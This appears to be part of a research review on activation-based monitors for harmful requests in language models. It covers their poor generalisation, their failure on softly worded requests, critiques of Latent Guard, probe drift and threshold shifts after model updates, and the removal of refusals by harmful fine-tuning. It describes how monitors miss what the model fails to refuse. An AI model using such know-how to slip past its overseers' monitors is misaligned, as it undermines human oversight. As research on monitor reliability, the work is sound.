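A probe that detects harm should also work on kinds of harm that were not in its training data. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories, such as employment scams and racial hate, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined the probes by taking the highest score, and tested the combination on HarmBench's harmful requests and a set of school mathematics problems. Average accuracy, which would be 0.5 by guessing, fell from 0.90 on familiar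 data to 0.65 for probes that read the output of the attention blocks, and from 0.89 to 0.60 for probes that read the residual stream.

Each probe was trained on only ten harmful and ten safe prompts, so this result may reflect the small training sets as much as the model. Some probes had clearly learned spurious patterns in the data. At one layer, the words that most strongly activated the weapons probe included "Halifax" and "spokesman".

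Wang and colleagues used larger training sets and still had this problem. Probes trained to distinguish one harmful dataset from Alpaca recognised at most 31% of HarmBench's requests, and in one case none. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so some probes may still have ranked harmful requests above benign ones and needed only a new threshold.

Wang and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models. After training on one harmful dataset, probes recognised this share of AdvBench's harmful requests:

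| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

The probes generalised badly in both, so safety training neither caused the weakness nor removed it.

### Same intent, softer wording

The opposite control keeps the intent fixed and changes how openly the request states it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of each harmful request. Softer wording made Gemma 4 much more likely to answer, and judges rated most of the answers harmful. Softer wording also weakened the harm signal in the model's activations. Two probes and a version of Zhao and colleagues' monitor, Latent Guard, flagged fewer of the softer requests and missed most of those the model answered.

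The probes may be reading the model's own estimate of harm rather than the words directly. If that estimate depends on wording, even a probe that read it perfectly would make the same mistakes. Either way, the monitor fails on the requests that the model fails to refuse.

### How Latent Guard works

Latent Guard is the most direct attempt to build a monitor that works when refusal fails. It reads the last token of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations follow harm more than refusal. At each layer it compares the activation *h* with two stored averages, one for harmful requests (*μ*⁺) and one for harmless ones (*μ*⁻):

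score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, *μ*⁺) − cos(*h*, *μ*⁻)]

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful average, so Latent Guard flags it.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reproduced this monitor on 15 open instruction-tuned models. The basic recipe compares 100 harmful requests that the model refused with 100 harmless ones that it answered, so the data cannot separate harm from refusal.

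Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this by adding harmful requests that the model had answered to the pool they sampled from. But safety-trained models answer very few of the blunt requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. In 14 of the 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful examples were still requests the model had refused, so the answered ones could barely change the average.

For part of their earlier analysis, Zhao and colleagues left out the closing tokens of the chat template so that models would refuse fewer requests. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that most of the lost refusals had become incoherent text. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share the model had actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. This weakens the evidence that activations keep their harm signal when a model accepts a harmful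 request.

### Harm or the coming refusal?

Mishra and colleagues had a better way to separate harm from refusal, which was to use prompts that one model refuses and another answers. For two models A and B, they computed

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

Here π_A is the AUROC of A's score for separating the prompts A refused from those it answered, counting only prompts on which A and B disagreed. π_B is the same for B. B answered every prompt in this set that A refused, and vice versa. If both scores only rank prompts by how harmful they look, and π_A is 0.7, then π_B must be 0.3 and Π is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, both AUROCs can be above 0.5 and Π is positive.

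Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. For comparison, Π was 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply would begin with a refusal. Zhao and colleagues' central finding, that the signal at the end of the request is mostly independent of whether that particular model refuses, therefore holds in many more models. Where the signal is read evidently matters more than the flawed training data.

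The signal is independent of refusal but could still be a poor detector, so Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful prompts included slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments and jailbreaks. The harmless ones included ordinary questions inside jailbreak wrappers and Alpaca instructions with alarming words added, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

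They also treated each model's refusals as a detector. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it flagged.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
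| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, end of prompt | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Text only, word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Text only, sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

These are medians over the 15 models. The linear probe and the text-only classifiers were trained on 2,000 examples per class, and Latent Guard on its original 100. Training Latent Guard on 2,000 raised its AUROC at the end of the request only to 0.65. The sentence embeddings come from a small separate network that summarises a text as a list of numbers, which makes them a stronger control than word counts. Llama Guard 3 is a language model trained as a safety classifier.

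At the end of the request, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models, and it didn't catch clearly more in any of them. The linear probe did much better, but only about as well as the sentence embeddings.

Latent Guard, applied at the end of the prompt, identified harmful prompts better than refusals did in 12 models, apparently by detecting the refusal itself in finer detail. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Another language model checked 135 replies that they had counted as answers to harmful prompts, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in different words. Many of the extra prompts that Latent Guard flagged were therefore probably ones the model had nearly or actually refused.

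Results from probes trained on more examples support this explanation. At the end of the prompt, a linear probe trained on 100 examples per class caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, while one trained on 2,000 per class caught 2.5 points fewer. If the advantage came from recognising harm, more harm labels should have helped, but they moved the probe away from the refusal signal. Across all 38 combinations of method, training set and position, only monitors that closely followed the model's decision clearly beat its refusals.

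### How far the reproduction goes against Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard did at least as well as Llama Guard 3 and still worked on jailbroken prompts. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of harmless prompts. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on plain harmless prompts instead, their linear probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreaks that models had answered, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, because it was largely detecting the unusual wording.

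At its published threshold, Latent Guard has the same problem more severely. In Gemma-3-12B, it missed 11% of harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers but flagged 79% of harmless requests in similar wrappers.

The comparison with refusals is somewhat unfair to monitors. Developers use a monitor alongside the model's refusals, so one that catches fewer harmful prompts overall can still be useful if it catches some that the model answers. Models refused under 5% of the harmful prompts framed as persuasive arguments, and most activation monitors caught more. On the same prompts, the linear probe at the end of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the sentence embeddings, with a clear advantage in all 15 models. This is the best sign in the study that activations contain information about harm that a text classifier misses.

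The study's other weaknesses matter less. The phrase list missed some refusals, but counting them would raise the refusals' detection rate and make the monitors at the end of the request look worse by comparison. Mishra and colleagues tested only two token positions, so a monitor that combines many tokens might do better.

### Which claims of preserved signal hold up

After safety training, a probe can still separate openly harmful requests from everyday ones, but this is weak evidence that it reads intent, because it would also work on any model that still represents topic and tone. Zhou and colleagues' early result and much of Llorente-Saguer's study of twelve models show only this kind of separation. Schwarz's pairs show how little a nearly identical probe may detect about intent.

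Tsatsos's comparison on XSTest is stronger evidence, because wording cannot explain why new probes improved after instruction tuning. Those probes might have been detecting the model's preparation to refuse. Schwarz's results reduce that doubt, because a probe could still distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic in abliterated models, which are modified to suppress refusal. Schwarz did not compare these models with their originals, so the distinction may have been clearer before abliteration.

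The evidence does not support the larger claim that the surviving signal gives developers an accurate check on the model that is independent of its refusals. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the signal at the end of the request was mostly independent of refusals, but it was no more useful than a good text classifier except on persuasive prompts. The signal at the end of the prompt detected more but largely repeated the model's own decision.

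Safety training could therefore have damaged a model's finer judgement of intent without most existing probes detecting it. Researchers could test this by fitting probes to minimal pairs of harmful and harmless requests in a base model and its safety-trained version, with a text-only classifier for comparison. Wu and Wei's pairs would suit this test, but their comparison of base and post-trained models used only true and false statements.

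## Old probes carried over to an updated model

A developer who updates a model can keep the old monitor instead of collecting labels and fitting a new one. Even if the update has erased none of the signal, the old monitor may rank inputs less accurately (drift), or it may keep its ranking but raise alarms at a different rate (a threshold shift). AUROC measures only ranking, so it can reveal drift but not a threshold shift, and a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise far too many or too few alarms.

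### Drift after quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan fitted linear probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These seven trained the models in general instruction following, safe behaviour such as refusal, or removing personal information from text.

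The four monitors were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and "refusal-compliance" (in practice, telling unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones). Duan ran 2,520 tests in total, testing each monitor at six layers with five probes per layer, each fitted to a different subset of the training data.

| Update | Tests | Median AUROC change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
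|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too wide to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are less reliable than one might expect from 2,520 tests. The 720 LoRA tests come from only six fine-tuned models, three for each original. Merging the added weights barely changes the model, so the third row mostly repeats the second. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also uneven, because Duan used only safety data for QLoRA, while the LoRA figures average over all three kinds of data.

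Quantisation probably does little harm to old probes, because its designers try to keep the model's outputs the same. But in a simulation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, found that storing weights in 4 bits rotated the refusal direction by about 15 degrees, while storing them in 8 bits had no detectable effect.

Fine-tuning seems to have shifted the signals rather than erasing them. In 42 of the tests, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the old ones had lost. For example, if an old probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a typical new one would reach about 0.948. Shire and Kim got a similar result with other models. Their new probes separated harmful from benign prompts about as well as the original probes had before the update, with a median AUROC change of +0.002.

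Monitors that read the model's answer may drift more than those that read the prompt. In 12 tests, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on answers and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. The sample is small, but the difference would matter because monitors of a model's own conduct usually have to read its answers.

### Why the refusal monitor held up

Fine-tuning affected the four monitors very differently. The table covers all the updates, including quantisation, and Duan measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

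| Monitor | AUROC before the update | Median AUROC change | Median detection change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

Duan notes that the refusal monitor stayed comparatively stable after safety fine-tuning, and concludes that retraining a behaviour need not make its monitor stale. Duan did not test why. One plausible reason is that safety training rewards a model for treating safe and unsafe requests differently, which is the distinction this monitor reads. Both models already refused many harmful requests, so training them to refuse more may have strengthened a direction they already used.

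However, the harmfulness monitor also separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and it reads the same token. It got worse mainly after safety-style updates, while fine-tuning on personal information lowered its AUROC by only 0.017. If safety training protected the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, it should have protected this monitor too.

A duller explanation is that the refusal monitor had more room for error. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

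AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

where *d*′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The refusal monitor's AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 3.5, compared with 2.3 for the harmfulness monitor and 1.5 for the personal-information monitor.

If an update reduces all these distances by 23%, AUROC falls by 0.023 for the refusal monitor, 0.054 for the harmfulness monitor and 0.062 for the personal-information monitor. Only the last two count as big drops, even though the proportional reduction in distance is the same for all three. In Duan's results, the lower a monitor's starting AUROC, the more fragile it was, as this explanation predicts.

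The refusal monitor also lost the least detection, and starting AUROC might not fully explain this. But its test set had only about 75 safe prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows less than one false alarm, which makes the measured loss very rough.

Other evidence suggests that refusal training can worsen a monitor's performance on the same kind of prompt. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples and tested probes on XSTest. According to Shire and Kim, the AUROC of standard probes fell by an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points across layers. That average includes layers nobody would choose for a monitor, but the drop is still a reason not to assume that a refusal monitor will work as well after refusal training.

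### How much a turned direction costs

Drift often rotates a probe's direction by an angle that researchers can measure. Llorente-Saguer took the mean-difference direction from each small base model and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. The table compares its detection rate with that of a direction fitted to the tuned model, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold was set again on the tuned model, so the losses in detection come from drift rather than a threshold shift.

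| Family | Angle between directions | AUROC, old / new direction | Detection, old / new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 / 0.975 | 59.7% / 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 / 0.987 | 81.5% / 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 / 0.988 | 75.4% / 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 / 0.979 | 17.5% / 75.1% |

In three model families, using the old direction instead of the new one lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3 it lowered AUROC by 0.057, and the old direction caught fewer than a quarter as many harmful prompts as the new one, a larger drop than the change in AUROC suggests. The reverse transfer also failed in Gemma-3, where the tuned model's direction caught 17.9% of harmful prompts in the base model, compared with 70.6% for the base model's own direction.

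AUROC can also understate smaller losses. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the old direction's AUROC was only 0.008 below the new one's, but its detection rate was 81.3%, compared with 90.7% for the new direction.

Old directions transferred better after refusals were removed (abliteration) than after instruction tuning. When Llorente-Saguer applied the tuned models' directions to their abliterated versions, AUROC was at most 0.003 lower than with a new direction. This was true even in Llama-3.2, where the old and new directions were 42 degrees apart.

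Tsatsos found that old probes could lose almost no performance even after fairly large turns. He fitted logistic-regression probes to four larger base models and applied them to two successors of each, the usual instruction-tuned model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples written with its reasoning model R1. The table gives the change in AUROC on XSTest relative to the same probe on the base model.

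| Base model | Distilled: angle, AUROC change | Instruction-tuned: angle, AUROC change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35°, −0.003 | 34°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35°, −0.011 | 24°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31°, +0.003 | 17°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31°, +0.010 | 17°, +0.006 |

These changes make the old probes look slightly better than they were, because most of the successors' activations were easier to classify than the base models'. The old probes were 0.006 to 0.033 worse than probes refit on the successors, which is still a small loss for a turn of up to 35 degrees.

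The difference between the harmful and benign averages can change direction without affecting an old probe's scores. In the two-number example used earlier, the averages differed by (3, 4), a distance of 5, and the probe's weights were (0.6, 0.8). If every activation also has a third number that is the same for all prompts before the update, the probe gives it a weight of zero. Suppose that after the update this number averages 3.5 higher for harmful prompts. The difference between the averages is then (3, 4, 3.5), which points 35 degrees away from the old difference, but the old probe ignores the third number, so its scores don't change. A refit probe could do better by using the third number, which would put the averages 6.1 apart.

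The result is different if the activations turn within the first two numbers. A turn of 35 degrees then shrinks the gap that the old probe measures from 5 to 5 × cos 35°, or 4.1. If both classes formed round clouds of equal size, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available to a refit one, where θ is the angle. For the distilled models this predicts 82% to 86%, but Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the turn was in directions that the probes did not measure.

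Gemma-3 fits this account better than its collapse in detection suggests. By the same formula, a 73-degree turn should have left 29% of the separation and an AUROC of about 0.72. The actual AUROC was 0.922, which corresponds to about 70% of the separation. The old direction therefore kept much more than the formula predicts, but too little for reliable detection at a strict threshold.

The two studies are compatible. Gemma-3's direction turned about twice as far as any in Tsatsos's models, and the largest loss was in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, whereas Tsatsos evaluated the transferred probes by AUROC. Llama-3.2, whose direction turned 39 degrees with an AUROC loss of 0.010, is similar to his models. His results do not show whether detection at a strict threshold held up as well as AUROC did.

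The angles are only roughly comparable, because Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring them, while Llorente-Saguer used unscaled activations. Tsatsos did this because a few very large coordinates otherwise dominate the result. Without scaling, his cosine for one distilled model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out.

Sampling adds some error too. Varshney gives a formula for the cosine one should expect between two mean-difference directions estimated from separate halves of the same data, in a model that hasn't changed:

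expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*d*

Here *n* is the number of prompts per class, *d* is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread of one coordinate. With 89 prompts per class, 1,536 coordinates and a measured ρ of 61.3, κ is 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982, so sampling alone would produce an angle of about 11 degrees. Much of this error cancels when researchers use the same prompts in both models, as they did here. A turn of 17 degrees could still be partly noise, but a turn of 73 degrees is too large for sampling error to explain.

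Some of the rotation probably affects the whole activation space, because Tsatsos's control directions, which were unrelated to harm, turned by similar amounts. Bakker and Louizos also tested probes that read the angles between an activation and a fixed set of example prompts. Those angles stay the same if the whole space rotates, and these probes degraded less after updates than standard ones.

### The same ranking with fifteen times the false alarms

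Tsatsos's results also show signs of a threshold shift. At their default threshold, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. AUROC on the same benchmark changed by at most 0.042, and it rose in two of the four families.

Shire and Kim studied this failure directly. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold through a public model update. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates, mostly to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes met Duan's criteria for being stale. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. Some of the results were:

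| Update | Change in false-alarm rate | Detection, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% / 79.1% | 0.917 / 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3% / 68.1% | 0.920 / 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1% / 42.7% | 0.909 / 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% / 57.0% | 0.916 / 0.916 |
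| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% / 36.5% | 0.978 / 0.973 |

The first row is the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% described earlier. (The table's multiplier is higher because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from many random splits of the data.) A simple calculation gives almost the same result. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts is then 2.33. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the 15% of benign prompts that used to score above 1.03 now cross the threshold. Harmful scores also rise by 1.3, so AUROC does not change.

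The same shift accounts for the apparent improvement in detection. An AUROC of 0.917 implies that harmful scores average about 1.96 in this example. About 36% of them are above the threshold of 2.33 before the update and 82% afterwards, close to the measured 39.6% and 79.1%. The monitor has not become better at recognising harm. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to give 1% false alarms, detection was 35.1%, a little lower than before the update, and drift caused that small drop.

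A probe at layer 16 of Mistral-7B flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before the update and 48.0% after it. The additional false alarms would be a nuisance for users with innocent questions.

The last row of the table is more worrying. After the Mistral chat model's update from version 0.1 to 0.2, the monitor missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter, while its false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value. AUROC barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would have noticed almost nothing. This is a single case, and the release also changed how the model handles long texts, so it is weak evidence of how often updates make monitors miss more harmful prompts.

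Scores can also spread out or bunch together. If the benign average stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the old threshold of 2.33 is now 1.55 standard deviations above the average, and about 6% of benign prompts cross it. Shire and Kim tested how much each effect mattered in 22 cases from the second half of their study where the false-alarm rate had clearly changed. Allowing for changes in both average and spread reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 cases, compared with nine when they allowed only for the change in average.

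Varshney used artificial scores to show why it matters whether the scores have shifted or the signal has weakened. Shifting all the scores together reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% but did not change AUROC. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

### Which updates move the threshold

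The first half of Shire and Kim's study mostly compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of its nine tests. The second half mostly covers updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, and the rate at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. This suggests that the first round of post-training degrades old probes the most. But the first half used plain prompts and the second used mostly chat-formatted ones, which may explain part of the difference.

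The separate stages of OLMo 2's training show the same pattern. False alarms rose almost sixfold between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, then by only about 5% with DPO and 6% with the final stage. The input again changed from plain text to chat format at the first step. Shire and Kim also cite a concurrent anonymous study, *Fighting the Drift*, which followed frozen probes through the training of OLMo 3 and Qwen3-4B. It found that most of the probes' loss relative to refit probes had arisen by the end of the supervised stage. Maruyama and Pace likewise found that OLMo 3's harm directions turned most at that stage.

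A threshold can shift without safety training. The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B tripled the false-alarm rate, even though both are base models.

To test whether safety data affects old probes differently from other data, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral-7B on Alpaca's everyday instructions and on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless. Each run lasted 25, 100 or 400 steps. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate was off its 1% target by a typical factor of 1.6 with Alpaca and 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF, averaged over layers. After 100 steps, the factors were 1.4 and 4.6. HH-harmless moved the rate even further from the target than PKU-SafeRLHF did at both lengths, but its conversations included some of the test prompts, so the PKU-SafeRLHF result is more reliable.

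The safety data mattered mainly because it moved benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. After 25 steps, PKU-SafeRLHF had moved the average benign activation by 51 units (each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations), at a cosine of 0.041 to the probe's direction, so the movement along the probe was about 51 × 0.041, or 2.1 units. Alpaca had moved the average by 29 units, but at a cosine of −0.001, so it had moved almost nothing along the probe. Both shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe, but in a space with 4,096 dimensions, even a small cosine can be enough to trigger many false alarms.

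Shire and Kim are cautious about what causes this movement. A model trained to refuse might start treating more prompts as candidates for refusal. But the safety datasets also contain far more harmful topics than Alpaca does, so the cause could be the subject matter rather than the refusal training. They also did only one training run for each dataset and length. They had predicted that longer training would do more damage, but it did not, and the largest errors came after just 25 steps.

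These results also limit what one can conclude from the stability of Duan's refusal monitor. Duan measured the monitor's AUROC and its detection rate at fixed false-alarm rates, but not how many false alarms it raised at its old threshold. The monitor could have kept an almost perfect AUROC after safety fine-tuning and still have needed a new threshold.

### Why the studies disagree about drift

Duan found a median AUROC loss of 0.037 after LoRA fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found a median loss of about 0.009 across nine LoRA runs. The two studies used different models, data and monitors, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference. The choice of layer may explain part of it. Shire and Kim chose the layer where each probe worked best before the update, whereas Duan's median covers six fixed layers, some of them presumably poor choices. In Shire and Kim's comparisons of released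 models, AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers.

How much a probe drifts may also depend on which tokens it reads. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers. Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens, Llorente-Saguer took the largest values across them, and Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a chat prompt mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and Laubrock found that post-training changed a model's answers largely through the tokens after the content. A probe that reads the end of a chat prompt should therefore drift more.

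Shire and Kim got different results in one of their extra checks, where they read the last token of the chat prompt instead of averaging over the user's message. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 raised the old probe's AUROC by 0.003 with the average but lowered it by almost 0.048 at the last token. The threshold results also differed. The update from Llama-3-Instruct to Llama-3.1-Instruct more than doubled the false-alarm rate with the average but cut it by at least half at the last token. They also selected a new layer for this check, so the token position may not account for all of the difference.

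## Fine-tuning that removes refusals and training that hardens them

"Adversarial fine-tuning" refers to two opposite kinds of training. One fine-tunes a safety-trained model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, so that it stops refusing. The other attacks a model during training, so that it learns to refuse even under attack. Removing refusals is a severe test of the harm signal, because answering every request doesn't require telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Training could therefore discard the distinction without making the model worse at the task.

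### Refit probes on models that have stopped refusing

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely affected the harmfulness signal. They therefore describe Latent Guard as robust to such fine-tuning. But they measured the signal coarsely, much as Latent Guard does, by checking whether a request was closer to the harmful or the harmless average. A request can move almost halfway towards the harmless average and still count as harmful, while a monitor with a strict threshold might already miss it.

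Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) test this more exactly in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They took three models that can write code and fine-tuned them on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. On a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, the share that succeeded rose from 8% to 98% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 25% to 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31% to 97% in Llama-3.2-3B. They then fitted new probes to the original and fine-tuned models, using the last token of 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts. The two sets of probes did about equally well at every layer, and AUROC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of the fine-tuned models.

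The models had therefore lost nearly all their refusals but kept the information that separates harmful from benign prompts. But without a text-only classifier for comparison, it is hard to say how much of that AUROC reflects the prompts' wording.

Tian and colleagues also tested SafeHold, a defence for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The next table compares the original models with the same models after harmful fine-tuning, with and without SafeHold. The figures cover five models, except in the last row.

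| Measurement | Original | Harmful fine-tuning | With SafeHold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal | 0.52–0.92 | 0.03–0.07 | 0.34–0.77 |
| Harmful code requests that succeeded, average | 52.0% | 95.1% | 23.1% |
| Average turn of the harmfulness direction | – | 54.4° | 20.4° |
| AUROC of refit probes, late layers (three models) | nearly the same as after fine-tuning | above 0.97 | no test |

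A turn of 54.4 degrees does not by itself show that harmful fine-tuning destroyed the signal. If a refit probe still works, the signal has only drifted. The largest turns were 72 degrees in Llama-3.2-3B and 69 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, and refit probes still worked in both. The change was drift in these two models and in Qwen2.5-Coder. The other two models, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, had no refit probes, so the angle alone can't rule out erasure there.

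Nobody applied the old probes to these models, but the cosine formula used earlier for a turned direction gives a rough estimate of how they would perform. After a turn of 54.4 degrees, an old probe would keep 58% of the separation, and an AUROC of 0.97 would fall to about 0.86. After a turn of 72 degrees, it would keep 31%, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.72. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because old probes in other models kept more of the separation than the formula predicts. The angles are also somewhat uncertain, since they come from only 48 harmful and 48 benign requests.

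### What SafeHold preserves

SafeHold adds two terms to the ordinary loss on the customer's data. Both use eight harmful prompts that the company has chosen in advance:

loss = customer loss + 0.6 × (change in the first-token distribution) + 1.0 × (−log-probability of a full refusal)

The first added term is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, but it covers only the first token of a reply. The second trains the model to produce every token of a written refusal.

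Neither term includes activations, yet the harmfulness direction turned much less with SafeHold than without it. A penalty on outputs cannot guarantee this, but keeping the old behaviour seems to have kept the old direction roughly in place. By the same formula, a turn of 20.4 degrees leaves an old probe with 94% of the separation. Old probes may therefore last longer on models that SafeHold protects, but this still needs a direct test.

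The second term is needed because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. After one harmful fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 of 110 harmful requests were at least 90% likely to get a reply that opened with a refusal. In 22 of those 32 cases, the model began to refuse but then wrote harmful content. A strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model will withhold harmful content.

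Tian and colleagues also looked at individual neurons whose activity distinguished harmful from benign requests. Harmful fine-tuning reduced the activity of 43.7% to 55.2% of these neurons, depending on the model. They call this suppression, but random changes would also reduce the activity of about half the neurons. With SafeHold, 63.4% to 76.7% of the "suppressed" neurons were more active than without it. Some of this difference would be expected even without an effect from SafeHold, because neurons picked for unusually low activity in one model tend to be more active in another. The refit probes are much better evidence of what happened to the signal.

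### Old monitors on the same kind of model

One experiment seems to show a loss of signal. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fitted mean-difference probes to Llama-2-7B-Chat and applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned versions that answered most harmful requests. One version had been trained on harmful requests and answers, and the other on examples that gave the model a new identity. The probes worked as well as before on the version with the new identity. On the version trained on harmful requests and answers, they still worked in the middle layers, but their performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19 of 32.

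Leong and colleagues conclude that training on harmful answers disrupts the harm signal in the upper layers. Their frozen probes can't establish that, because a change in the signal's direction would have affected the probes in the same way. Tian and colleagues refit their probes after similar training on three other models, and the probes worked in the late layers, so drift is the more likely explanation. The two kinds of fine-tuning seem to cause different amounts of drift. Training on harmful answers moved the activations for harmful prompts much further than those for harmless ones, while the identity training moved both by similar amounts.

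Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether a monitor's old threshold still works after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models from four families on up to 100 harmful examples, then applied probes from the original models. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run at the largest number of examples, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or less in 49 of them. Accuracy tended to be lower where the probe scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

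This is mostly a threshold shift. Lee and colleagues tried to correct it by setting a new threshold from benign prompts alone. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 97% on a test set in which two thirds of the prompts were harmful. Flagging every prompt would score 67%, so the new threshold worked very well in some cases and was useless in others. A developer would also need some harmful examples to know which case applied.

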